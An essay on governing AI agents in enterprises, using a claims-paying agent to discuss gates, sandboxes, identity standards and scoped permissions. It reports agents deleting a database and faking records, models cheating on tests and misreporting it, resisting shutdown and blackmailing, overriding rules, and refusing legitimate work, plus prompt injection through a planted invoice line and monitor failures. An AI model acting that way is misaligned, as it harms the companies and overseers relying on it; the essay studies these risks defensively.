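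Agents' speed makes the problem worse. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure among agents can spread before a person can intervene, and that supervision designed for human pace becomes overloaded. They want companies to rely more on automatic limits. Telang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. It then produced thousands of fake records and misleading messages, which slowed the recovery.

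Managers also monitor employees by asking them what happened, but this works poorly with agents. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five models tested by the AI Security Institute called their conduct wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards whether they had cheated.

### Sanction

Punishment deters people who have something to lose. A clerk who steals risks losing a salary and a reputation, and possibly going to prison. The instance of the claims agent that paid the thief may cease to exist when its task ends, and it has no later career to protect. Shutting it down prevents further payments, but the threat of shutdown does not reliably make the next instance more careful. An agent also cannot offer a bond, because it owns nothing. Its supplier can give a guarantee, and courts can hold companies liable, but these measures influence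 the people who build and run the agent rather than the agent itself.

Written warnings have some effect on cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. With the harshest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Because those instructions combined the threat with the list, the overall drop may be due to clearer rules rather than the threat. Seeing another agent's cheat rejected is also a weak deterrent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 34% of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, compared with 94% of those who saw one accepted.

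Akidau notes in a footnote that future agents might respond to threats after all. He cites experiments from 2025 in which models attempted blackmail to preserve themselves, and others in which 8 of 13 models resisted being shut down before they had finished a task. He calls this "both opportunity and warning". The warning seems more important, because an agent that acts to avoid shutdown might also hide its mistakes for the same purpose.

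### Many copies, one flaw

Reid and colleagues consider identical flaws across many copies of an agent to be a problem with no equivalent in a workforce of people who think independently. If forty claims handlers each have an independent 5% chance of believing any given forged invoice for €480, a thief who sends one forgery to all forty can expect two payments on average, or €960. If forty identical copies of an agent that 5% of forgeries deceive replace the handlers, the same thief has a 95% chance of receiving nothing and a 5% chance of receiving forty payments, or €19,200.

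The average loss per forgery is the same in both cases. But a thief who can keep trying against identical copies will eventually find a forgery that works, and can then use it on all of them. Real copies fall somewhere between the two cases, because a model's output is partly random and each instance has its own context. An advantage of copying is that one correction to the agent's instructions or tools reaches all forty copies at once, while retraining forty people takes longer and gives less consistent results.

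### Do agents still go along with bad plans?

Coding agents do stop to ask questions, and some models object to what they are about to do, so it now looks too simple to say, as Akidau did in April 2026, that an agent doesn't push back against a poor instruction unless someone has told it to. But an objection may not change what the model does. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in a cybersecurity exercise and then carried them out anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

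These are imperfect tests of Akidau's claim because the models broke sound instructions, while he is concerned with agents that faithfully follow a foolish one. A direct test would give current models plans that are permitted but plainly unwise and count how often they object or stop. Without such results, nobody can say how much newer models have improved.

Agents also do more than people ask. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents and labels 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions. The complaints are unverified, a language model labelled them, and satisfied users rarely post, so the percentages do not show how often agents misbehave. They do suggest that excessive obedience is only part of the problem. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list did so without being told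 to.

The insurer would be unwise to count on the claims agent's judgement as a safeguard. The agent's objection helps only if something outside the agent responds to it, such as a payment system that holds any payment the agent marks as doubtful.

### The gaps in written rules

Human judgement matters so much because no employer can write down everything a worker should do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why contracts are incomplete. The parties cannot foresee every situation, and covering even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Some matters cannot be proved to a court, and sometimes the parties deliberately leave a question open until they know more. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

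One example, adapted from a thought experiment in AI safety research, is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't take vases into account. An employee whose contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed. Law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract, and both she and her employer rely on it.

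A rule against breaking vases would fail if the boxes held medical equipment that injured patients needed urgently, because breaking the vase might then be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and to count that against an action. They think outside penalties will be hard to transfer to AI, but they see a closer parallel to guilt and shame, because designers can build a penalty for predicted disapproval into the system itself.

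They wrote in 2018 about systems with explicit reward functions. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can often describe the relevant custom. But Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules it broke in the cybersecurity tests, which suggests that knowing a rule does not ensure that a model will obey it. An agent may therefore fill a gap in its instructions sensibly most of the time and still not give its owner the assurance that a person's fear of consequences provides.

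A written policy for an agent is thus an incomplete contract with weaker support from law and custom. Telang and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that posts confidential contract terms in a company chat because it reads "share transparently" as permission. Most employees would know not to do this, so few managers would think to write the exception down.

A longer policy helps only up to a point. When Kouremetis listed forbidden behaviours, some of the cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure. Strict rules can also block useful work. Telang and colleagues describe a company whose lawyers insisted that its support agent never mention a certain competitor. Once engineers tightened the restrictions, the agent began refusing legitimate questions.

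Economists who study incomplete contracts ask who has the right to decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation. A company likewise needs to settle who decides when an agent's instructions don't cover a case. The insurer could require the claims agent to pass unfamiliar cases to a named clerk, and it could build the most serious prohibitions into the payment system. Telang and colleagues recommend placing a check like this between an agent's proposal and its execution. One of them founded a company that sells a platform for governing agents.

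The usual devices for managing people carry over to very different degrees:

| Device | Human trait it relies on | Do agents have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting before hiring | Fairly stable character and ability | Partly. Tests of one copy apply to the others, but only until the model, instructions or data change. |
| Bonuses and promotion | Desire for money, status and a career | No. Rewards shape a model in training, usually before the company buys it. |
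| Supervision by a manager | Working at a pace another person can follow | Often not, although companies can record agents more fully than people. |
| Asking what happened | Memory, and fear of being caught in a lie | Not reliably. |
| Dismissal and prosecution | Something to lose | No. Written warnings reduce some misconduct but act as instructions. |
| Expecting staff to object | Independent judgement and willingness to refuse | Partly. Some models object and then proceed. |
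| General instructions that leave room for common sense | Knowledge of shared norms and a wish to respect them | Partly. Models recognise many norms but do not always follow them. |
| A second signature | A second person with different weaknesses | Not if the second signatory is a copy of the first. |
| Locked doors and spending limits | None, provided the person cannot remove them | Not needed. These work on agents under the same condition. |

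## Enforcing rules outside the agent

The central design principle of Akidau's O'Reilly essay is that rules and records belong in systems that the agent cannot read, change or avoid. Rules enforced this way restrict the agent whether or not it agrees with them. Akidau calls this "out-of-band" governance. He compares the alternative, putting the rules in the agent's instructions, to leaving confidential files unlocked and asking an employee not to look at them.

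The principle has three parts. The agent should neither have access to the rules nor know that they exist. Configuration, rather than a model's judgement, should settle each decision, so that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. Enforcement should also work across all of a company's systems, because a limit inside one vendor's product does not restrict the agent's access to the others.

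### Prompt rules and gates

The insurer could write "never pay more than €500 without approval" in the claims agent's instructions. The model would read this along with the claim file, the invoice and the rest of its input, and would usually follow it, but no other part of the system would enforce the limit. Nathalie Baracaldo of IBM Research calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) accepts such prompts as guidance but warns companies not to mistake them for a control.

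A gate is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each tool call before it runs. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that takes the facts it needs from the company's own databases, so an agent cannot get a payment through by asserting that the customer has agreed to it. The gate allows a call only if some rule permits that kind of action, every requirement that applies is met, no prohibition applies and no necessary fact is missing. It also keeps a history of earlier calls, because otherwise the claims agent could settle a €2,000 claim as four payments of €500, each of which would pass on its own.

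### How instructions fail

An agent can lose its instructions during a long task. When the conversation outgrows what the model can take in at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the rules, and by the tenth summary, about two were missing.

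Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that seven models never broke a rule while it was in view, but broke it in 30% of runs after one summary. The rate ranged from 0% for one model to 59% for two others. Models broke company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, far more often than norms they learn in training, such as not disclosing personal data. Chen deliberately used short summaries, which made rules more likely to be lost. A simple fix brought violations back to zero: the software put the rule back after each summary. The loss of instructions is therefore a reason to manage prompts carefully as well as to build gates.

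An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its prompt. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent requests that would lead it to break a company policy. The agent broke the policy in 98.5% of those episodes when it had not seen it, and in 14.8% when the policy was in its prompt. With the policy in its prompt, the agent also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests. An insurer still could not accept about one breach in every seven requests of the first kind.

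Planted text is harder to fix, because a model reads its instructions and the repair invoice as one input. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), calls such systems "inherently confusable". It advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to focus on safeguards that limit the system's actions without relying on a language model.

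### A second model as guard

Some companies have another model check each call. Akidau objects that this adds a second layer with the same weaknesses, and measurements by Shang and colleagues partly support him. When they used general-purpose models as guards, violations got through in 10% to 24% of episodes, so most of these guards did no better than the agent did with the policy in its own prompt. A guard they trained for the job let violations through in 8.2% of episodes, and it blocked slightly fewer legitimate requests than the prompted agent refused.

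Adding guards helps less if they fail on the same cases. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) cites research in which models gave the same wrong answers far more often than expected by chance, and one piece of injected text subverted several monitors. A guard that reads the repair invoice is also exposed to the line planted in it. Akidau's objection is a good reason not to make a guard model the final barrier, but a trained guard can still catch some of what the agent misses.

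### Jing's experiment

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, compared prompt rules with enforcement outside the agent by running 313 test cases on eight versions of a system, from one with no controls to one with a full set. The cases included ordinary office tasks, openly dangerous operations such as deleting protected files, disguised forbidden operations, attempts to misuse an approval, and deliberate faults in the control system. In the full version, one component drafts an action, a gate checks it against fixed rules, an executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval works once, and only for the exact content the gate checked. A sandbox in the operating system also limits which files the agent can alter, whatever command it uses.

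For the comparison, Jing told Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then ruled on 150 of the cases, five times each. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. That figure overstates their disobedience, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission even though it followed the instructions. Jing assumed that an unsupervised agent would grant its own request. Repeated rulings by the same model on the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

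The main result for outside enforcement concerns the disguised operations, of which 117 could actually run:

| Controls in place | Disguised operations that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 115 (98.3%) |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) |
| Full set of rules, approvals and records | 36 (30.8%) |
| The same, plus the sandbox | 9 (7.7%) |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 operations that the other controls had missed. A gate that inspects a command's wording will miss some of the many ways to write it, whereas the sandbox acts at the point where a file would change. The insurer should therefore put its €500 limit in the payment system rather than in a filter that reads the agent's requests.

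The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 relevant operations against the real one, five took effect, which is almost the same rate, but the simulation had predicted none of those five. Switching off the real sandbox let through 45 of 88 operations that it had previously stopped, so the sandbox contributes a lot even if the exact figure is uncertain. The full system did worse on openly dangerous operations, letting through 23.0% of them, again counting requests for approval as permission.

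The full system also refused six of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%), while the prompted models failed to carry out at most one of 30. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its list of permitted folders differed from the gate's. An administrator could correct this mismatch.

Jing, the sole author, built the system, wrote the tests and ran them on one Windows computer. Jing tested the prompted models on only a sample of the cases, and had them judge proposed actions instead of carrying out tasks. Other teams have found large effects with working agents, though they too were testing their own systems. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) studied a simulated airline agent with the airline's policy in its prompt. The agent broke the policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed a booking or other record, and a gate cut this to 2.6%. Under a more lenient reading of the rule about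 customer confirmation, the rate without the gate was 36.8%.

### Vague rules and faulty ones

A gate needs a condition that a program can test, such as "no more than €500" rather than "take care with suspicious claims". Akidau acknowledges that a rule against personal data leaving the company's data environment is easy to state but hard to apply in borderline cases. Baracaldo recommends fixed enforcement wherever the policy is precise, and accepts a model's judgement where the policy cannot be made precise, as with a ban on hateful speech.

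A company can often replace a vague rule with a precise one, but the precise rule can also block legitimate actions. Yu and colleagues allowed a simulated banking agent to pay only accounts that the user had named or that appeared in past transactions. No payment reached an attacker's account, whereas attacks on the unprotected agent had succeeded 46.5% of the time. But the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In one of those tasks, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the gate blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. At the insurer, the same rule would have blocked the €480 payment to the thief, but it would also block the first payment to any honest repair shop.

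*Sapien* (2026) offers a compromise in which fixed rules can call a model to decide only whether a vague condition is met. The answer may be wrong, but the model controls no other part of the decision.

Precise rules can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer into rules for their gate. One draft rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, which blocked the tools that perform authentication. Automatic checks found that 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail drafts could not work as written, and repaired or rejected them. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Sankar and colleagues used computer-checked proofs to show that their gate applies its rules exactly, but the proofs do not test whether the rules themselves are right.

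A gate can also look safe because it lets the agent do very little. In one test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecoms tasks, which rarely required changes, success barely fell.

Testing a gate therefore means running both forbidden and legitimate work through it. Jing found four defects in the system this way and none by reviewing its design. One of them turned errors into refusals, so the system appeared stricter when part of it had stopped working. A boundary can also be missing where everyone believes it exists. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests that should have had no internet connection. A misconfiguration left them online, and Claude models broke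 into real companies' systems.

### Whether the agent should know the rules

Akidau wants the rules to be invisible because an agent that can read a policy can look for ways around it, either on its own or under an attacker's influence. He concedes that an agent can still learn a lot about the rules by seeing which actions fail. But a rule can be protected from change without being hidden. A €500 limit in the payment system applies to the claims agent whether or not the agent knows the figure. If the agent knows the limit, it can send a €2,000 claim straight to a clerk instead of first attempting a payment that will fail.

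Sankar and colleagues tested part of this by comparing a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. With the explanation, blocked calls across five models fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose by two percentage points, which may be due to chance. The agent Shang and colleagues tested also broke its policy far less often once it could read the policy.

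Secrecy is more useful when knowing the rule would help a thief. If the insurer examines claims above a certain amount more closely, an agent that knows the amount might reveal it to a customer who asks cleverly. A list of prohibitions can also redirect misconduct, as it did in Kouremetis's tests. The insurer could reasonably tell the agent about its payment limit and keep its fraud thresholds secret. Both rules protect the insurer mainly because the agent cannot change or bypass them, so Akidau's demand for complete invisibility goes further than the evidence supports.

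### Training and gates together

Akidau accepts that better models make governance easier. Gates are still needed, even though the best models now rarely cheat in tests, because training mostly instils norms that many companies share. The €500 limit is specific to the insurer and may change next month, and Chen's agents lost rules of this kind most readily. A gate also takes little time or money to run. The one that Yu and colleagues built decides in microseconds without calling a model, whereas the prompted models in Jing's study cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

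An agent's good behaviour still matters wherever no gate applies. Baracaldo recommends training the model well as one of several layers of defence, even though training never closes every gap. Gates check an agent's tool calls but not what it tells people. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel tests, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply succeeded 41.0% of the time without the gate and 30.2% with it. If the claims agent wrongly told a customer that her policy did not cover theft, she might never file a claim, and the payment system would have nothing to check.

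## Identity and delegation

The payment system can apply a trainee's €200 limit to the claims agent only if it knows that the agent is working for that trainee. An agent's identity is the information that distinguishes it from every other agent and user, together with a way to prove that information. A staff number refers to one person for as long as they work at the company. "The claims agent", by contrast, could mean any of four things:

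- the model, which thousands of other companies may also use
- the configured agent, which is the model plus the insurer's instructions, tools and permissions
- the running instance, which is one copy working on one claim
- the person it acts for, here the clerk who asked for the settlement

After a wrong payment, the insurer needs to know the model, the configured agent, the instance and the person whose authority the agent used. The model may have a fault that its supplier already knows about, and the configured agent's instructions may need correcting. The insurer can use the instance to find other payments worth checking.

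*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the online login standards body OpenID Foundation, argues that an agent's identity should include its model, version and capabilities, so that other systems can consider them when deciding what to let it do. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived, unique identity, because agents may exist only briefly, update themselves and serve many users at once.

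### Copies, updates and saved memories

Suppose the insurer runs a hundred copies of the claims agent for thirty clerks. All use the same model and configuration, so only the instance and the clerk distinguish one payment from another. The shared name is still useful, because a flaw in one copy probably exists in the other ninety-nine.

If the supplier replaces the model overnight, the agent's owner and purpose stay the same, but the insurer's earlier tests may no longer apply. The insurer therefore needs a stable name to preserve the link to the agent's history, and a version that changes to show the update. In their concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues asked whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task, and this case suggests that it needs some of each. If the supplier changes the model without announcing a new version, the recorded version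 will be wrong, however secure the credential is.

An agent resumed from saved memory is harder to classify. Suppose an insurance clerk's agent stops on Friday to wait for a police report, and on Monday a new process loads its memory and continues. Human workers don't raise the question of whether this is the same worker, because their memory and body stay together. If the insurer treats Monday's process as the same instance, it may also restore Friday's permissions, even though the clerk has since moved to another department. It is safer to issue a new instance identity, check the clerk's authority again and record which earlier instance the memory came from. This also works if somebody loads the same memory twice, since the two copies can make different payments and so need separate identities.

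Some tasks outlast a user's login session. South describes an agent that spends weeks setting up accounts and equipment for a new employee. A credential tied to the session would expire long before the agent finished, so South recommends giving the agent a durable identity separate from the user's. An attacker who stole that identity could misuse several company systems for a long time. The insurer can limit this risk by keeping the durable identity in its own registry and giving each running instance only a short-lived credential.

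### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Many organisations do none of this. In their August 2026 post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo say people commonly give an agent their own credentials. They draw on public comments and conversations with industry but give no figures, so the post is better evidence of how these shortcuts fail than of how common they are.

If all hundred copies share a key, the insurer cannot trace or stop an individual copy. Fisher and Galluzzo consider credential sharing especially damaging in finance and health care, where organisations may need to prove who was behind a transaction if that person later denies it.

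Long-lived keys create a different problem, because an instance that exists for two minutes may carry a key that works for a year. Fisher and Galluzzo note that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A key found there may still work long after the instance has gone.

Some people run an agent on their own computer under their own account. The agent can then open everything its user can open, and other systems attribute its actions to the user. If a clerk denies making a payment, an insurer cannot tell whether the agent made it or the clerk stole the money and is blaming the agent. Local agents are also hard to list in a central register. Fisher and Galluzzo expect local agents to persist and recommend restricting them, for example with a sandbox.

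An agent with its own identity can still impersonate its user if it asks for her password during a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets agents ask people for more information, but it warns against using this feature to request sensitive information.

### Issuing an identity to an instance

One alternative to stored keys is SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities. Booth and colleagues list it among the standards NIST is considering for agents. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, a program that implements the framework, issues an identity. SPIRE relies on a helper program on each machine. It calls this helper an "agent", although no language model is involved. For the claims agent, the process would work like this:

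1. An administrator registers the claims agent's name with a central SPIRE server, along with properties that a running program must have to receive that name. These might include the user account it runs under or its location in the file system.
2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document from the cloud provider. The server checks the document with the provider.
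3. The server sends the helper the registered entries for that machine and signs the corresponding identity documents.
4. A new instance of the claims agent starts and asks the helper for an identity. The helper asks the operating system about the instance instead of relying on what the instance reports about itself.
5. If the instance's properties match a registered entry, the helper gives it the identity document.

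The document is usually a certificate in the format that secure websites use, and it comes with a private key. The instance proves its identity by signing data with the key, without sending the key itself. SPIFFE also supports signed tokens but recommends certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can present it as their own. Nobody has to put a permanent password in the agent's configuration. The certificates and keys used instead expire quickly, and CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* points out that a stolen key is useless after it expires.

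SPIRE does not automatically give each of the hundred copies its own name. If they all run the same program under the same account, they match the same entry and receive the same name. The insurer could run each copy under a separate account, or have the software that launches them assign each one a number and include it in later credentials.

SPIRE checks the program and the machine, not the model's judgement. If the claims agent uses a model that runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier could update the model overnight without changing any property that SPIRE checks. The insurer must therefore record the model version separately.

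### Naming both the clerk and the agent

A SPIFFE identity identifies the calling program but not the clerk it is working for. To identify the clerk, the insurer can use OAuth, a standard that lets people give one program limited access to another without sharing a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines an extension that can put the program's and the clerk's identities in one token.

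The clerk logs in and receives a token that represents her. When she asks for a settlement, the claims agent sends this token to the insurer's authorization server, the system that issues permissions. It sends a second token that represents the agent, which could be its SPIFFE identity in token form if the insurer has set up the server to accept it. The server checks both tokens. The clerk's token may also contain a field naming who is allowed to act for her, which the server can compare with the agent's identity. If the checks pass, the server issues a new token for the payment system.

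The main fields of that token might look like this under delegation, and like the last column if the agent impersonated the clerk:

| Field | Meaning | Delegation | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iss | Who issued the token | Insurer's authorization server | Insurer's authorization server |
| aud | Where it is valid | Payment system | Payment system |
| exp | When it expires | 10:31 | 10:31 |
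| scope | What it permits | Pay claims | Pay claims |
| sub | Whose authority it carries | Clerk 212 | Clerk 212 |
| act | Who is acting | Claims agent, instance 17 | Absent |

With the delegation token, the payment system can apply both the clerk's limit and the agent's, and its log can show that instance 17 made the payment on clerk 212's authority. With the impersonation token, the payment system can't distinguish the agent from the clerk. Both tokens comply with the standard. The server can't issue a delegation token if the agent sends only the clerk's token, and it may leave the agent out of the new token even if the agent sends its own as well. So even if a supplier assures the insurer that its product "supports token exchange", the insurer's logs may not name the agent.

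The same format can record a chain of delegation. If the claims agent passes a fraud check to a second agent, the new token names the second agent as the current actor and lists the claims agent inside that entry as an earlier actor. Both agents still act on the clerk's authority. The token does not show that the head of claims gave the clerk her authority, so the insurer must look for that in its staff records.

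The standard by Jones and colleagues treats the token's list of earlier actors as information only. A system that receives the token must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. If a suspicious agent passed the task to the fraud-check agent, the claims database therefore cannot use the list to refuse the fraud-check agent access. An investigator can still use the list after the event.

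Cancelling the clerk's original token also does not automatically cancel the tokens derived from it. A short lifetime limits the damage, and the token in one of the standard's examples lasts only a minute. But an agent that can make ten €500 payments a second could still pay out €300,000 in that minute. South recommends limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, because expiry times work poorly for fast agents. A token valid for one payment would limit the loss to €500.

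### Longer chains and other organisations

South concludes that existing standards work well for an agent that uses several tools inside one trust domain, a set of systems that rely on the same authority to identify users and programs. The claims agent fits this description if it uses only the insurer's own database and payment system. South's conclusion moderately strengthens Akidau's argument, because it means companies can already build much of his identity pillar for internal agents.

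Delegation is harder to manage across a chain of agents. South wants each step to narrow the permissions it passes on, and the last system in the chain to be able to verify every step back to the original user. If a central server issues a new token at every step, the organisation keeps control and can cancel permissions more easily, but each request takes longer. Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent create a more restricted token without contacting the issuer. They suit fast-changing networks of agents, but if the clerk withdraws her permission, the insurer has no immediate way to cancel tokens that agents have already passed on. South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem.

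A chain can also break at a tool. MCP originally had no authentication and later adopted OAuth for the connection between an agent and a tool server. When South wrote, MCP had not fully standardised how that server should identify itself to the system behind it, such as a sales database, so companies often wrote their own solutions. If one of those solutions uses a shared key, the final system's log may record neither the clerk nor the agent, even though the agent identified itself correctly at the start.

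Recognising an agent across organisations is harder still. SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the machines where programs run, but the insurer cannot inspect an independent repair shop's machines. South describes a financial adviser's agent that collects a customer's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single authority can vouch for the customer and the agent at all three. One proposed solution is to exchange the first organisation's token for one that the second accepts, while preserving the names of the user and the agent. This requires the organisations to trust each other's tokens, which is both a business and a technical decision.

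Current standards are also designed for agents that work for one person at a time. In one of South's examples, a chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a group chat. The agent can see salaries because the officer can, and it may reveal them to colleagues who shouldn't have access. South found no popular protocol for agents shared by several people. Agents that operate websites by clicking and typing are also difficult to identify, because they send the website almost the same signals as the user would.

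South's paper is more than a year old, but newer documents describe some of the same gaps. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) writes that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to classify those actors. Two products could therefore both record delegation but be unable to process each other's records. The proposal was an individual draft from April 2026, not an adopted standard. In August, Fisher and Galluzzo still described several standards for passing authority between programs as emerging. They added that work on giving consumers' agents credentials linked to their users was at an early stage.

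### NIST's project

NIST's concept paper of February 5, 2026 proposes a project on the easier part of the problem, agents inside enterprises, where organisations have more control over both the agents and the systems they use. The project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, although later phases could cover public-facing agents. Even if the project succeeds, the insurer may still not know how to recognise a repair shop's agent.

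The comment period closed on April 2 and drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme notice for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, where it plans to publish material and take feedback continuously. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".

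Fisher and Galluzzo's post in August drew on the comments. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post in the agent series, followed on October 27. The project's main goal is a practice guide based on a working example that NIST builds from commercial products. In November that example was still at the planning stage, so companies had advice from NIST but no tested design to copy.

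Responses to a separate NIST request about agent security were similar. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several companies it lists as supporting special identities for agents, such as Okta and Cloudflare, sell identity or security services. There is more disagreement about which technology to build on. SpruceID, which sells digital credentials, wants NIST's demonstration to compare OAuth delegation with credentials that carry their own permissions.

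### A valid identity and a wrong payment

Some critics think this effort answers the wrong question. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that an identity layer will show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. Several readers made related points in comments on Fisher and Galluzzo's post. One noted that an agent can drift away from what its user originally wanted even when every identity is known and every permission is valid.

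The line planted in the repair invoice works even when every credential is valid, so the critics are right about this. A token naming the clerk proves that she delegated authority to the agent, but it doesn't prove that she wanted this payment. An insurer that treated the token as proof of her approval would blame her for something she never saw.

Identity is still necessary, even though the objection shows that it is insufficient. A system that judges whether a payment matches the clerk's wishes must first identify the clerk. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol as one way to connect a person's identity to their wishes. The user signs a record of the original instruction and later signs an approval of the specific purchase. For tasks authorised in advance, the agent can create the second record itself if the purchase meets the signed conditions exactly.

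A similar record could have stopped the thief if the clerk had signed an instruction to pay a particular repair shop at a particular account. An instruction to "settle this claim" would not have helped, because the thief's payment would have matched it just as well as the legitimate one. More precise instructions give better protection but leave the clerk with more of the work she wanted the agent to do.

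### The privacy cost

A log that ties every payment to a clerk also shows what she worked on, when and how quickly. The insurer could rank its staff using a record it created for fraud investigations. South warns that when agents carry traceable identities between organisations, their records can be combined into detailed profiles of the people they act for. An agent that books medical appointments and pays bills would reveal far more about its user than one that settles bicycle claims.

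Jones and colleagues advise organisations to put only necessary data in a token, which may mean using a pseudonym. The payment system needs only a code and a limit, not the clerk's name. The insurer can keep the list that connects codes to names in a separate system and consult it when something goes wrong. It can also use a different code for each outside company, so two of them cannot link their records by matching codes.

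South describes cryptographic methods that could go further by letting an agent prove it is authorised to see medical data without revealing who it is, but they are still difficult to fit into existing identity standards and regulations. Pseudonyms are easier to adopt, but they protect the clerk from her own employer only if the insurer restricts who can open the list matching pseudonyms to names, and for what purpose.

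## Authorization and the limits of permission

After the payment system identifies the agent and the clerk it is acting for, it still has to determine whether the payment is allowed. Most companies base permissions on a person's job. A database administrator, for example, gets an administrator's permissions and keeps them, because the work goes on all day. In his O'Reilly essay, Akidau argues that agents have tasks rather than jobs, so treating an agent like an employee gives it "a role's worth of permissions for a single task's worth of work".

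A claims clerk can open every claim in the department because she might have to handle any of them. An agent settling one bicycle claim needs only one file, one policy and one payment. If the agent has the clerk's full access, an attacker who hides instructions in an invoice could use the rest of it. Surapani and colleagues also consider roles too coarse, because a role such as "support assistant" covers permissions that ought to vary with the user, the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

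Companies accept broad roles for people partly because narrow ones are a nuisance. Akidau mentions having to file a ticket for access at two in the morning. This reason is weaker for agents because software can request and receive a narrow permission in a fraction of a second, but deciding what the permission should contain is still hard.

An AI assistant caused minor harm when it removed a stranger from an Australian gym's waiting list. Its user presumably had the right to manage only one customer's bookings, but the booking system accepted a change to someone else's, regardless of how the assistant gained access. Limiting the assistant to its user's own rights would have protected the other customer, however the assistant interpreted its task.

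### Calculating a permission

Akidau wants each permission to cover one task, expire quickly, allow only what every party in the chain may do, and be overridden by any absolute prohibition. For example, an agent that needs three tables of a billing database at 2:00 should be able to read those three but not see the others. Its access should end by 3:00, or perhaps by 2:01.

These properties combine into a rule that a system can evaluate at every tool call:

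effective permission = (agent scope ∩ human scope ∩ task scope) − prohibitions

Each scope is a set of actions. The symbol ∩ keeps only the actions in all three sets, and the subtraction removes anything on the prohibited list.

Suppose the claims agent may read claims and policies and pay up to €500, while the clerk may read claims and pay up to €2,000. The task covers only the claim for the stolen bicycle, and the insurer forbids changing bank details.

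| Requested action | In agent scope? | In clerk's scope? | In task scope? | Prohibited? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Allow |
| Read another customer's claim | Yes | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| Read this customer's policy | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Pay €380 on this claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Allow |
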